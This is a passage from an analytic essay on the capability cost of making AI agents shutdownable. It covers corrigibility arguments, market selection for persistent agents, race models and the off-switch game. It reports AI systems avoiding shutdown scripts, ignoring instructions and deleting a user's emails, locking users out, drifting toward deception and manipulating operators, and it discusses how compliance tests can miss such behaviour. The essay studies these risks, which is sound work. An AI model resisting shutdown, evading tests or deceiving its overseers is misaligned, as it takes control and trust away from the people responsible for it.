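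Developers could therefore try to build impatient agents, by rewarding them less for what they achieve later. Thornley finds this promising but notes that impatience also makes an agent less useful. Suppose blocking the button would make the agent miss 20 facts now but let it discover 101 more later. To leave the button alone, the agent must be so impatient that it demands slightly more than five times as much later for anything it gives up now. Such an agent would also turn down any investment that only quadrupled its money. If blocking the button made the agent miss 90 facts instead, demanding a 13% return would be enough.

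This approach therefore sacrifices little capability only if the agent must give up nearly as much to interfere with the button as it could gain from doing so. Developers can increase what the agent must give up by improving safeguards, but the possible gain also grows as agents take on more valuable work. If there were 10,000 facts to discover and blocking the button still meant giving up 20, the agent would have to demand a 500-fold return.

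However, the theorem assumes that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes. A POST-agent has no preference between (i, j) and (i, shutdown), because they are runs of different lengths, so the theorem's argument fails at that step. The theorem does show that one way of making agents shutdownable could greatly reduce their capability, and this helped prompt Thornley to look for another. But a neutral agent still forgoes whatever an ordinary patient agent would gain by controlling the button, which is the loss Thorstad complains about.

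### Obstacles and orders

In *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, an essay on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares make the broader claim that training an AI to be corrigible works against training it to be intelligent. They argue that solving hard problems means finding strategies nobody anticipated and getting around obstacles instead of giving up. A programmer's restrictions are also obstacles to whatever the AI is trying to do, and the same kind of thinking finds a way past them. They call corrigibility "anti-natural" for this reason.

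Yudkowsky and Soares expect that if developers train an AI to suspend its problem-solving whenever somebody tries to correct it, that exception will be fragile. The AI might learn a rough substitute for corrigibility that looks right in training but fails once the AI is more powerful. They also point out that an AI will achieve its current goals more easily if nobody changes them, so it has a reason to resist correction, just as a person who objects to murder would refuse a pill that made them enjoy it. They conclude that trying to make an AI both very capable and very corrigible is likely to break its capability, its corrigibility, or both.

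Only the first of these outcomes is an alignment tax. If corrigibility fails and capability survives, the developer has a powerful agent that won't stop, which is a safety failure rather than a loss of performance. The point about the pill also applies more to retraining than to shutdown, since an agent could resist having its goals changed without objecting to being switched off when its job is done.

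The argument about obstacles does apply to stopping. A coding agent should work around a missing software library, but not around an order to stop. If it can't tell these cases apart, its developers have to choose between an agent that gives up too easily and one that ignores orders. Biyani and colleagues found low rates of non-compliance, which suggests that current models can usually tell the cases apart when the order is clear. This is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, who predict that the conflict between overcoming obstacles and obeying orders to stop will get worse as AIs become more capable. They don't measure the conflict at any level of capability, so their argument doesn't provide an estimate of how much capability an agent loses by being shutdownable.

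### An imaginary corrigible system

The forum essay *Paying the corrigibility tax* takes a more practical approach, describing an imaginary AI system and what would happen if its designers made it corrigible. The system starts with control of a web browser and searches for actions that lead to a good outcome. One component predicts how each action would change the world, and another scores the predicted world. A planner chooses which actions to explore further and whether to carry them out or only simulate them. The search ends when the system finds a world that scores above a target.

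The essay then goes through a list of principles of corrigibility written by Yudkowsky. Several of them would make the system less capable.

Operators can give the system only bounded tasks, which limit the space, time, knowledge and effort involved. They would start with questions whose answers they already know and work up to something like a cure for cancer that people can understand. They could not give it open-ended work, such as making the world as good as possible, where a very capable system might otherwise be most valuable.

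Under *mild optimisation*, the system looks for an adequate outcome rather than the best one. Before acting, it has to find several different plans that meet the target and choose one at random. If it found plans worth 70, 80 and 95, for example, it would get about 82 on average, 14% less than an unrestricted system that took the 95. The scoring also has to be close to pass or fail, so operators must be able to describe success precisely in advance. Because the system can't act while it is still searching, it can't use the results of early actions to improve its predictions.

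The system can ask its operators for advice, and the rest of the search waits until they reply. Operators also check some of its scores by hand, and can change a score or suspend the search. At these points, a search that could otherwise explore thousands of possibilities at once moves only as fast as a person can work.

A rule that the system must not model other minds in accurate detail would reduce capability the most. The strictest version might exclude the most capable general models altogether. It would also make negotiation, teaching and sales very difficult, because they all depend on predicting how people will react.

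The essay concludes that corrigibility might be straightforward to add to such a system but would make it much less capable, and that a corrigible system would also take longer to build than an equally capable one without the restrictions. This is the author's judgement about a design that nobody has built, and the essay reports no measurements to support it. The essay also assumes that none of the components has goals of its own. It gives no design for the principle that the system should let people switch it off, saying only "Left as an exercise."

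That omission makes the essay a poor guide to how much capability an agent would lose by being shutdownable, because an agent can stop on request without satisfying the whole list. For example, it can understand other people well and still shut down when they tell it to. The restriction most relevant to stopping is one of the essay's ideas for limiting the system's impact. Before acting, the system would predict what would happen if it did nothing further, and it would halt if the result looked bad. An operator could then interrupt it partway through a job with less risk of leaving a mess. But the system would have to give up any plan that passes through a bad intermediate stage, such as moving a company's records to a new database in a way that leaves neither copy complete for an hour.

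## The view that competition favours agents that persist

Even a small shutdownability tax could matter a great deal if customers can buy a competitor's agent without it. Persistent agents, which tend to continue a task despite obstacles, pauses or orders to stop, may get more done. Developers and customers would then keep choosing them, even though few of them want agents that are hard to stop.

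### Selection in training, development and sales

The argument applies to how developers train an agent, which versions they keep, and which agents customers buy. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes training as the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful AI systems. It suggests that selection after release, as developers and users replace agents based on performance, could become more relevant later.

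In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task many times and a program rewards the attempts that succeed, which makes the behaviour in those attempts more likely. Suppose the reward is 1 for finishing the task and 0 otherwise, and an agent that is ordered to stop would have a 60% chance of finishing if it carried on. Ignoring the order yields an average reward of 0.6 and obeying it yields 0, so training reinforces ignoring it. To remove that incentive, the developer would have to give a reward of at least 0.6 for stopping. If training contains no stop orders, it can't directly reinforce ignoring them, but the agent still gets a lot of practice at carrying on when something goes wrong.

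The developer then tests several versions and keeps the one that scores best. If the test counts only finished tasks, a version that stops because it isn't sure it has permission scores the same as one that can't do the job. Over many releases, the developer would tend to discard cautious versions.

Customers compare agents by how much work they finish and how much staff time they need. A customer may prefer an agent that does slightly worse work but can run all night without supervision. Customers may also instruct agents to finish a task no matter what happens. People who habitually approve every request may see little point in an agent that keeps asking for approval.

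### Hendrycks's evolutionary argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, presents this process as a form of evolution. He uses three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin, which together are enough for natural selection in any population, living or not:

- *variation*: individuals have different traits;
- *retention*: each generation resembles the one before;
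- *differential fitness*: some variants spread faster than others.

Hendrycks argues that AI agents will meet all three conditions for natural selection, because companies will adapt agents to different jobs, base new agents on old ones, and copy or imitate the most successful.

Hendrycks compares an AI that is easy to deactivate with one so embedded in daily operations that deactivating it is inconvenient. People will deactivate the easy one more often, leaving the other to spread. The inconvenient AI can survive without disobeying anyone, because its operators are reluctant to switch it off. Hendrycks adds that an AI could encourage this reluctance by arguing that an easy off-switch makes it less reliable. Tests of obedience can miss such behaviour. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation would count an agent as fully compliant if it manipulated its operator into never requesting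 a shutdown.

Agents with looser rules may also do better because they have more options. Hendrycks gives the example of an agent instructed to avoid getting caught breaking the law. It can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and will do better whenever breaking the law is useful and nobody would notice. The same would be true of an agent that obeys stop orders except when ignoring them is useful.

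His evidence that competition already erodes safety comes from the history of AI. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, IBM's 1997 chess program. Deep-learning systems perform better and can do more kinds of task, but even their makers don't fully understand them. This shows that developers will give up transparency, which is one safety property, for better performance. It is much weaker evidence that they will give up the ability to stop a system, because an opaque system can still shut down whenever its operator wants.

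*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, presents a newer version of the evolutionary argument that distinguishes "breeder" scenarios from "ecosystem" scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control which systems reproduce. In an ecosystem scenario, selection happens in an open environment without that control, as it might if AIs copied themselves across the internet. The market for agents is still mostly a breeder scenario, so the argument that competition favours persistent agents has to be based on what developers and customers choose.

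### Rivalry and spending on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models why developers might choose less safety than they would like. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level q between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − q wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability q and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams.

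Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth qe more than letting a rival win, so the team gains εqe/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε, so it loses ε/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain and the loss are equal, which happens at

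**q = μ / (en)**

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ = 1, the chance of disaster is:

| Number of teams | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | 60% | 80% |

The risk of disaster can rise when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. With two teams, enmity of 1 and μ = 2, the model gives no risk if neither team knows either capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if both teams know both. A team that knows its rival is close behind has more reason to cut back on safety.

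The shutdownability tax matters here because teams in the model cut precautions only to gain speed. If complete safety slowed a team down by τ instead of 1, the same reasoning would give q = μ/(τen). With five teams, enmity of 1 and μ = 1, teams would choose complete safety once τ fell to 0.2. Teams can therefore keep a precaution despite rivalry if it slows them down little enough.

The model has one winner and one possible disaster, whereas companies sell agents year after year to customers who can change supplier. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises some newer models with different assumptions. In a model by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. They can race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues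 find that when the industry is divided among more firms, a larger share of a fixed pool of resources goes towards speed.

Another recent model makes unsafe development risky for the company that chooses it. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies race by repeatedly choosing between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each round. The leader wins a prize, but unsafe moves increase a company's own risk of losing everything it has earned.

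*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates the expected payoffs when each company always plays safe or always plays unsafe. If both play safe, each expects 59. A company that plays unsafe against a safe rival expects 121.6 before allowing for its risk of losing everything, so it gains by playing unsafe unless that risk is above 51.5%. Against an unsafe rival, a safe company expects only 5.4 and an unsafe one expects 68 before allowing for the risk, so playing safe is better only if the risk is above 92.1%. When the risk is between these two figures, both companies may settle on safe play or both on unsafe play, and neither would gain by changing alone. A large prize for the leader can therefore make companies accept very high risks, and unsafe practices are hard to abandon once a competitor has adopted them.

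### How fast a small advantage spreads

A simple calculation shows how a small advantage could change the market for agents. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose less interruptible agents and shutdownable agents each start with half the market. In each product generation, the ratio of the less interruptible agents' share to the shutdownable agents' share grows by a factor of 1 + s. After t generations, the less interruptible agents have

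**share = (1 + s)<sup>t</sup> / (1 + (1 + s)<sup>t</sup>)**

This assumes that s measures how much more useful the less interruptible agent is to its buyer, as a fraction of the value of the shutdownable agent's work. The buyer may also suffer more incidents that a reliable stop would have prevented. If h is the buyer's expected loss from these extra incidents, as a fraction of the same value, the factor becomes 1 + s − h, and shutdownable agents gain share when h is greater than s.

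| Product generations | s = 0.05, h = 0 | s = 0.2, h = 0 | s = 0.05, h = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 56% | 71% | 46% |
| 10 | 62% | 86% | 42% |
| 20 | 73% | 97% | 35% |

If developers release a new generation every three months, 20 generations take five years. The advantage might not last that long, because developers of shutdownable agents can copy whatever makes their competitors' agents more useful. If they caught up after five generations, a rival with s = 0.05 would stay at 56%.

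Buyers may also have difficulty estimating h. Suppose a less interruptible agent does work worth $50 a month more than a shutdownable one, and an incident costs $20,000. The extra $50 is worthwhile only if incidents happen less than once in 400 months of use. At that rate, a business with one agent would wait an average of 33 years for an incident, while a business with 400 agents would average one a month. The small business would gain $50 every month and might never have an incident, so it could easily choose the wrong agent unless it learned from incidents at other businesses.

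Buyers also have little reason to count harm to other people. An agent that sends thousands of unwanted messages may do very little harm to its owner but a great deal to the recipients. Suppose the extra incidents do 0.12 of harm in total but only a quarter of it falls on the buyer, so h = 0.03. With s = 0.05, the less interruptible agents reach 60% of the market after 20 generations, even though they do more harm than good. If all the harm fell on the buyer, their share would fall to 19%.

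### Persistence through obstacles and resistance to orders

The most doubtful step in the argument is from useful persistence to disobedience. An agent persists through obstacles when it retries a failed download, finds another way to run a broken test, or resumes work after a computer restarts. It disobeys when it carries on after someone with the authority to stop it has told it to stop. Customers will pay for an agent that gets past obstacles, but they rarely benefit when it ignores their own orders. If developers can build an agent that gets past obstacles and still stops when told to, less interruptible agents may have almost no advantage.

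Selection could still produce disobedience by accident if disobedience tends to occur with the trait being selected. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how selection for one trait can change another. The researchers gave 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. The copies differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before its task. Agents earned money for submitting any answer, and the researchers replaced bankrupt agents with new ones that had altered versions of the most profitable survivors' prompts.

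One market fined agents for wrong answers. Over ten runs, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. Another market charged agents for every *token*, or piece of text, they produced, regardless of accuracy. Their answers shrank from about 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10% because this model does arithmetic better when it writes out its working. Their prompts came to include instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" and "no reasoning". The agents didn't know the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory, so they couldn't have been planning to exploit the market.

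When the researchers removed and replaced agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, although this change wasn't statistically significant. Selection therefore caused the collapse in the token market. The experiment doesn't measure whether agents stop when told to, and no sensible customer would keep paying for wrong answers to sums. But customers may rarely test whether an agent stops, which would make them much like a market that doesn't check accuracy. If finishing more tasks is linked to ignoring stop orders, as answer length is linked to accuracy here, buyers could select for disobedience without knowing it.

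Only a little evidence suggests that they go together. In Biyani and colleagues' tests, Qwen never fell for the hidden stop requests but often failed to comply with genuine ones, though this is a single model. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) mentions research from 2023 in which models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback. That training rewards answers that people like, not finished tasks, and models may not act on the preferences they state.

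### Breeding for docility

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's three conditions, but they deny that this makes selfish AIs likely. Dog breeding meets the conditions too, and it has produced many meek and obedient dogs because breeders killed aggressive animals or prevented them from breeding. As long as people decide which AIs to copy, they can select for docility in the same way.

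Boudry and Friederich also point out that some dangerous technologies have become safer under competition. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and one that neglects safety can lose customers. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to expensive legal settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, in large part because of regulation.

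Aviation is a favourable example for Boudry and Friederich because airline passengers have an unusually direct interest in safety, whereas the people an AI agent harms may have no connection with the customer who chose it. They make the comparison conditional on consumer demand for safety, strict regulation and liability laws. They also warn that a domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army might want the most lethal AI it can get. Their argument shows that deliberate selection can favour agents that stop, but whether it does will depend on what buyers want.

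Müller and colleagues think the comparison with animals is too reassuring. Boudry quotes them in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* as saying that breeders select animals for traits such as fur colour, which don't affect how easy the animals are to control, while developers will select AIs for cognitive capacity, "closing the very gap that enables human control". Boudry answers that chess programs now play far better than any person and are no harder to control. But chess programs, like MuZero, can't interfere with their off-switches, so they are poor evidence about agents with access to files and servers.

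They also say that developers aren't the only ones selecting AI models. Even if a developer chooses docile models, the businesses that build products on them may want agents that hold people's attention or evade filters. Boudry compares these businesses to the thousands of farmers who bred medieval crops for their own purposes, and expects that their varied demands will make all AIs less likely to develop the same bad traits. This is a good reply where customers want different things, but it is less persuasive about supervision, because nearly every customer would like to spend less time on it.

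The main point of *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) is that breeders can judge complex AIs only by their behaviour, so testing can miss rare but catastrophic failures. To be 95% sure that an agent ignores fewer than one stop order in 10,000, a developer would need it to pass about 30,000 independent tests without failure, and even then the result would apply only to orders and tasks like those tested.

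Boudry expects developers to respond to bad behaviour by retraining the model, which puts misbehaving models at a disadvantage. This argument is strong for failures that customers notice. If an agent locked a business out of its own computers, for example, the developer would have a commercial reason to fix it and an example to train against. The argument is less reassuring about behaviour that looks good. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) describes a model in which usefulness and the ability to deceive evaluators both help an AI spread, so selection increases both. It suggests using objective criteria instead of human judgement, which could remove the pressure to deceive people specifically. A shutdown test could do this by checking whether the agent's processes have ended instead of relying on the agent's report.

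Deception may also affect what customers buy. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), language-model agents that competed and revised their own strategies drifted towards deception across 50 scenarios, even though honest strategies could still work. A customer might therefore choose an agent because it claims to stop reliably, and discover only in an emergency that it doesn't.

### Observations that would test the argument

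Researchers could test the selection argument by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, rewarding one only for finished work and the other also for obeying genuine stop orders. If the copy rewarded only for finished work became less compliant as training went on, this would support the argument. If it got better at overcoming obstacles but still stopped when told to, that would count against it. Both copies would need opportunities to prevent stop orders as well as to ignore them. Biyani and colleagues note that their tests cover only goals that the model receives in its instructions, and that a model might resist more strongly in pursuit of a harmful goal it had acquired in training.

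A useful test of selection by developers is to compare the versions they release with the versions they reject. If the argument is right, higher-scoring versions will tend to obey fewer stop orders, and developers will release them anyway. The argument would be doubtful if scores and obedience were unrelated, or if developers regularly rejected their best-scoring version because it didn't stop reliably.

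Researchers could test the argument about customers with sales records for agents that have similar prices and abilities but differ in how reliably they have stopped when told to. If the argument is right, less interruptible agents should gain customers. It would look much weaker if buyers paid more for a reliable stop, or left a supplier after an incident at another company. A preference for agents that ask for fewer approvals wouldn't be enough to confirm the argument, because an agent that never asks for approval may still stop as soon as someone tells it to.

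## The view that a reliable stop is worth its price

A customer who can stop an agent loses less when it goes wrong. In the competitive argument, these avoided losses only reduce the advantage of persistent agents. On the opposing view, they are often larger than anything the customer gives up by choosing a shutdownable agent, so even a customer who cares only about money should want one.

### The off-switch game

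*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a robot and a person. The robot has a plan worth U to the person, where U may be negative. Its goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it is uncertain what U is. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing its off-switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch the robot off.

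A robot that decides alone can do no better than carry out the plan when its expected value, E[U], is positive and switch itself off otherwise. That is worth max(E[U], 0), the larger of the two numbers. If the robot waits for a person who knows U and stops every bad plan, each negative value becomes 0, and the expected result is E[max(U, 0)]. The stop therefore adds

**E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)**

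The robot's expected benefit from letting a person stop it is never negative, and it is positive whenever the plan could turn out either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this benefit to the value of information. The robot learns from the person's decision whether the plan is good, and free information can't make a sensible decision worse on average.

"The Off-Switch Game" was written to explain why a robot might leave its off-switch alone. Because the robot in the game has the same interests as the person, the formula for the robot's incentive to do so also measures what a deployer gains from a working stop.

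### How large a loss the stop can justify

Suppose an agent's job earns $10 nine times in ten and otherwise loses $50. Without a stop, the job is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = $4 on average. With a perfect stop, it is worth $9. If the stop cost nothing, the shutdownability tax would be (4 − 9)/4, or −125%.

Now suppose that making the agent shutdownable takes a fraction f off the good outcome. The job is then worth 9(1 − f), which is more than $4 as long as f is below 5/9, or about 56%. If the overseer catches only half the failures, the other half cost $2.50 on average, and the limit falls to about 28%. In general, if p is the chance of failure, G the gain, L the loss and c the share of failures that the overseer stops, the deployer breaks even at

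**f = (c × p × L) / ((1 − p) × G)**

provided the job would have been worth doing without a stop. With the same gain and loss, the limits are:

| Chance of failure | Value without a stop | Value with a perfect stop | Limit on f, perfect stop | Limit on f, half of failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $9.94 | $9.99 | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| 1% | $9.40 | $9.90 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 10% | $4.00 | $9.00 | 56% | 28% |
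| 20% | $0 (not worth doing) | $8.00 | 100% | 38% |

At a failure rate of one in a thousand, even a very small tax outweighs the benefit, so the competitive argument is strongest for reliable agents doing cheap work. If each failure cost $5,000 instead of $50, the highest tax worth paying at that rate would return to 50%.

The bottom row shows the strongest case for the stop. A job that fails one time in five loses $2 on average, so the deployer wouldn't give it to an agent without a stop. A perfect stop makes the job worth $8. With these payoffs, the stop adds the most value when one job in six fails, because at that rate the deployer is undecided about using an agent without one. A developer who offers a reliable stop may therefore win work that a persistent agent would never get.

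These limits apply when the alternative is no stop at all, but most deployers already have an external stop. A disposition to stop should get credit only for the extra failures it prevents. If an external stop catches 80% of failures and the disposition raises this to 90%, then in the original job the disposition is worth giving up only about 6% of the good outcome. Thorstad's question of how likely agents are to resist shutdown also matters, because further training adds little if an agent would have complied anyway.

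### Stopping in time

A stop reduces the loss only if the overseer notices the failure and gives the order, and the agent stops before the damage is complete. If the overseer notices 80% of failures, but 40% of the damage has already happened by the time the agent stops, the stop prevents 48% of the total loss. The limit in the original example is then about 27%.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm with her before acting on her email. According to Fortune (2026), it started deleting her inbox anyway, and she wrote that "I couldn't stop it from my phone" and had to run to her computer. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, puts the loss at hundreds of emails. Yue had an external stop, but it took her too long to reach. A stop that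 worked from her phone would have saved most of the emails deleted while she ran.

### Losses that fall on other people

Yue lost her own emails, so she had good reason to want a better stop. A deployer has less reason when the damage falls on someone else. Suppose the deployer bears $10 of the $50 loss in the example and strangers bear the other $40. To the deployer, the job is worth $8 without a stop and $9 with a perfect one, so the deployer will give up at most 11% of the good outcome to have the stop. If everyone's losses are counted, the limit is still 56%. When the stop would sacrifice between 11% and 56% of the good outcome, the deployer will choose the agent without it, although the shutdownable agent is better overall. A company that would go bankrupt before paying for all the damage from a disaster has a similar reason to undervalue the stop.

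The person overseeing the agent usually also works for the deployer. If a job earns the deployer $10 and costs strangers $50, that person has no financial reason to stop the agent, even if it would obey. Liability rules can change this by making the deployer pay for the harm.

### Customer backlash

Customers may also punish developers whose agents resist shutdown. A contributor to an online forum discussion about corrigibility predicts that, without any corrigibility training, models would disable shutdown scripts, lock people out of their computers and change passwords to prevent manual shutdown. The contributor expects that the public and business customers would then protest and the developer's profits would suffer.

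Something like this protest took place in May 2025. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 would often lock users out of systems or email the press and the police in tests where the users were doing something seriously wrong and the instructions encouraged initiative. VentureBeat reported that developers responded angrily, and one wrote "i will never give this model access to my computer". An Anthropic researcher replied that the behaviour didn't occur in normal use. The episode makes the forum prediction more believable, but angry posts don't show that Anthropic lost sales, and the model acted to stop wrongdoing, not to avoid shutdown.

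The forum contributor guesses that enough corrigibility to satisfy customers takes about 3% of a developer's resources today, and possibly more. In a rough model of how this share might grow, each doubling in the length of task that AI can complete requires twice as much corrigibility training but only 1.5 times as much training overall. After ten doublings, corrigibility's share of the total would be (2/1.5)<sup>10</sup>, or about 18 times, as large. The contributor thinks this is manageable because developers currently devote few resources to shutdownability. Whether it is manageable depends heavily on the starting share, since 0.3% would grow to about 5% but 3% would grow to more than half.

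The same person doubts that the commercial incentive will last. Once AI has made the economy about ten times larger, people may understand little of what their agents are doing, and corrigibility might stop being useful to them. The off-switch game supports this worry. An overseer who can't tell good plans from bad ones would choose which jobs to stop no better than a coin toss, and stopping half of them at random would cut the value in the original example from $4 to $2.

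### Overseers who stop good plans

Even a less confused overseer can do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off-switch.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow for an overseer who makes mistakes in both directions. If s is the share of good runs that the overseer wrongly stops, their result implies that waiting for the overseer beats going ahead when

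**p × c × L > (1 − p) × s × G**

The left side of the inequality is the harm that the overseer prevents, and the right side is the good work that the overseer blocks. In the original example, an overseer who catches every failure can wrongly stop up to 56% of good runs before the stop does more harm than good. If failures occur once in a thousand jobs, wrongly stopping one good run in 200 cancels the benefit. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects that Wängberg and colleagues represent a mistaken person as someone trying to minimise their own utility, which is an odd description of a mistake. The objection doesn't affect the inequality, which needs only the two error rates.

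People may make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model an overseer who lets a plan go ahead with probability

**1 / (1 + e<sup>−U/β</sup>)**

where a larger β means worse judgement. If β is 10, the overseer wrongly stops 27% of the good runs in the example but lets through fewer than 1% of the bad ones, and the job is worth about $6.55. The stop is still a good buy. If β is 50, the overseer stops 45% of the good runs and lets through 27% of the bad ones, and the job is worth about $3.60, less than it would be with no stop.

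Even an overseer with perfect judgement can stop a good plan for lack of information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an agent that has obtained some code for deleting files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the agent knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

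| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs the old version** | +3 | −5 |
| **Computer runs the new version** | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the person stops it on the old version, where the code is worth −1 on average, and lets it run on the new one. The overall average payoff is then 1. It rises to 1.75 if the agent runs old-version code without asking and waits only when it has new-version code, so an agent that always waits gives up 43% of what the pair could get.

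However, an agent that made every decision itself would average only 0.5. If it could tell the person which code it had, the person would run the code only when it matched, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that when one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision. But partial communication can lead the agent to defer less often when both act optimally. Their model also assumes that asking has no drawbacks, whereas an agent that waits hours for an answer loses some of these gains.

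The agent may also disagree with the deployer about how much the stop is worth. Suppose it puts the chance of failure at 1 in 1,000 and expects the overseer to wrongly stop 1 good run in 100. It estimates that waiting would, on average, lose about 10 cents of good work to prevent 5 cents of harm, so it will bypass the switch. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10, the deployer would have gained almost $5 from the stop. The agent's overconfidence makes the stop especially valuable to the deployer while leaving the agent little reason to accept it.

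Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) discusses a related objection to the research programme of Russell's group at Berkeley. MIRI, Yudkowsky's organisation, argues that an agent that defers because it is unsure what people want will stop deferring once it thinks it has learned all it can from them, even if it has learned the wrong thing.

Developers can't fix this by making the agent as unsure as possible. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied the robot's uncertainty, it produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. They conclude that building systems that people can turn off is likely to reduce the value those systems generate, so their formula is an argument for accepting some loss.

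### Checking the disposition before buying

A stop is worth having only if it works, and a buyer can't easily check that. Yue had first tested her agent on a small "toy" inbox, where it earned her trust, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, which relays a TechCrunch report. She thinks the larger volume of real email triggered compaction, in which an agent condenses its record of earlier messages to save space. If so, compaction may have removed her instruction, and no test on a small inbox would have revealed the problem.

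Small changes in wording can also change the result. Thorstad reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues warned models from 2025 that requesting another maths problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three of the thirteen models, including Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88–95% of runs. When told to allow shutdown, Grok 4 still avoided it 72% of the time. When the researchers gave that instruction priority over all others, the figure fell to 2%. A buyer could therefore find that the same model usually avoids shutdown or almost always allows it, depending on the wording. In the comments on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, an employee of Palisade Research, which ran the experiment, adds that resistance increased when the researchers moved the instructions from the user's message to the developer's.

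Another commenter there argues that a leading model's behaviour in an obviously artificial test doesn't show what it would do in a real situation, just as an actor's role doesn't show the actor's personality. This goes too far for ordinary failures, since a model that ignores stop orders in a test has at least shown that it can ignore them. But passing is much weaker evidence if the model can tell that it is being tested.

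This uncertainty reduces what buyers will pay. In the original example, a perfect stop is worth $5 a job. If buyers think only half the agents advertised as stopping reliably do so, they will pay at most $2.50 a job for the claim. A developer who has to spend $3 a job to make the claim true will lose money, although the stop is worth more than it costs. If such developers give up, a smaller share of the remaining claims will be true, and buyers will pay even less.

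An external stop is easier to check, which helps explain why companies can sell kill switches as separate products. A buyer can press the switch during a trial and see whether the agent's processes end. But if the agent didn't try to interfere during the trial, the buyer doesn't know whether the switch would stop an agent that does.

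## Performance costs measured in reinforcement learning experiments

The taxes calculated so far are based on invented payoffs. Researchers have also trained small agents to accept interruption or shutdown and compared them with ordinary ones. Most of these experiments use *gridworlds*, small boards on which the agent moves one square at a time. Gridworlds take little computing power to run, and researchers can often calculate exactly how well an agent could have done. But they leave out most of what makes an agent's work valuable, so researchers can learn more from them about which algorithms resist being stopped than about how much value is lost by stopping an agent.

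### How interruptions bias learning

An operator who interrupts an agent while it is still learning may accidentally teach it something. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to switch the robot off and bring it in, so it earns nothing. If both jobs take equally long, going outside earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the operator only wanted to keep it dry.

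Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. An *interruption scheme* has three parts:

- I, a rule for when to interrupt, which might equal 1 if someone has pressed the button and 0 otherwise;
- π<sup>INT</sup>, the policy that the agent follows during an interruption, such as standing still or backing away from a cliff;
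- θ<sub>t</sub> (theta), the probability at time t that a call for interruption takes effect.

If π is the agent's own policy, it takes action a with probability

**θ<sub>t</sub> × I × π<sup>INT</sup>(a) + (1 − θ<sub>t</sub> × I) × π(a)**

If the operator always interrupted the agent in the same place, the agent would never find out what lies beyond that point. The scheme therefore lets the agent ignore some presses of the button, starting with a lower θ<sub>t</sub> and raising it towards 1.

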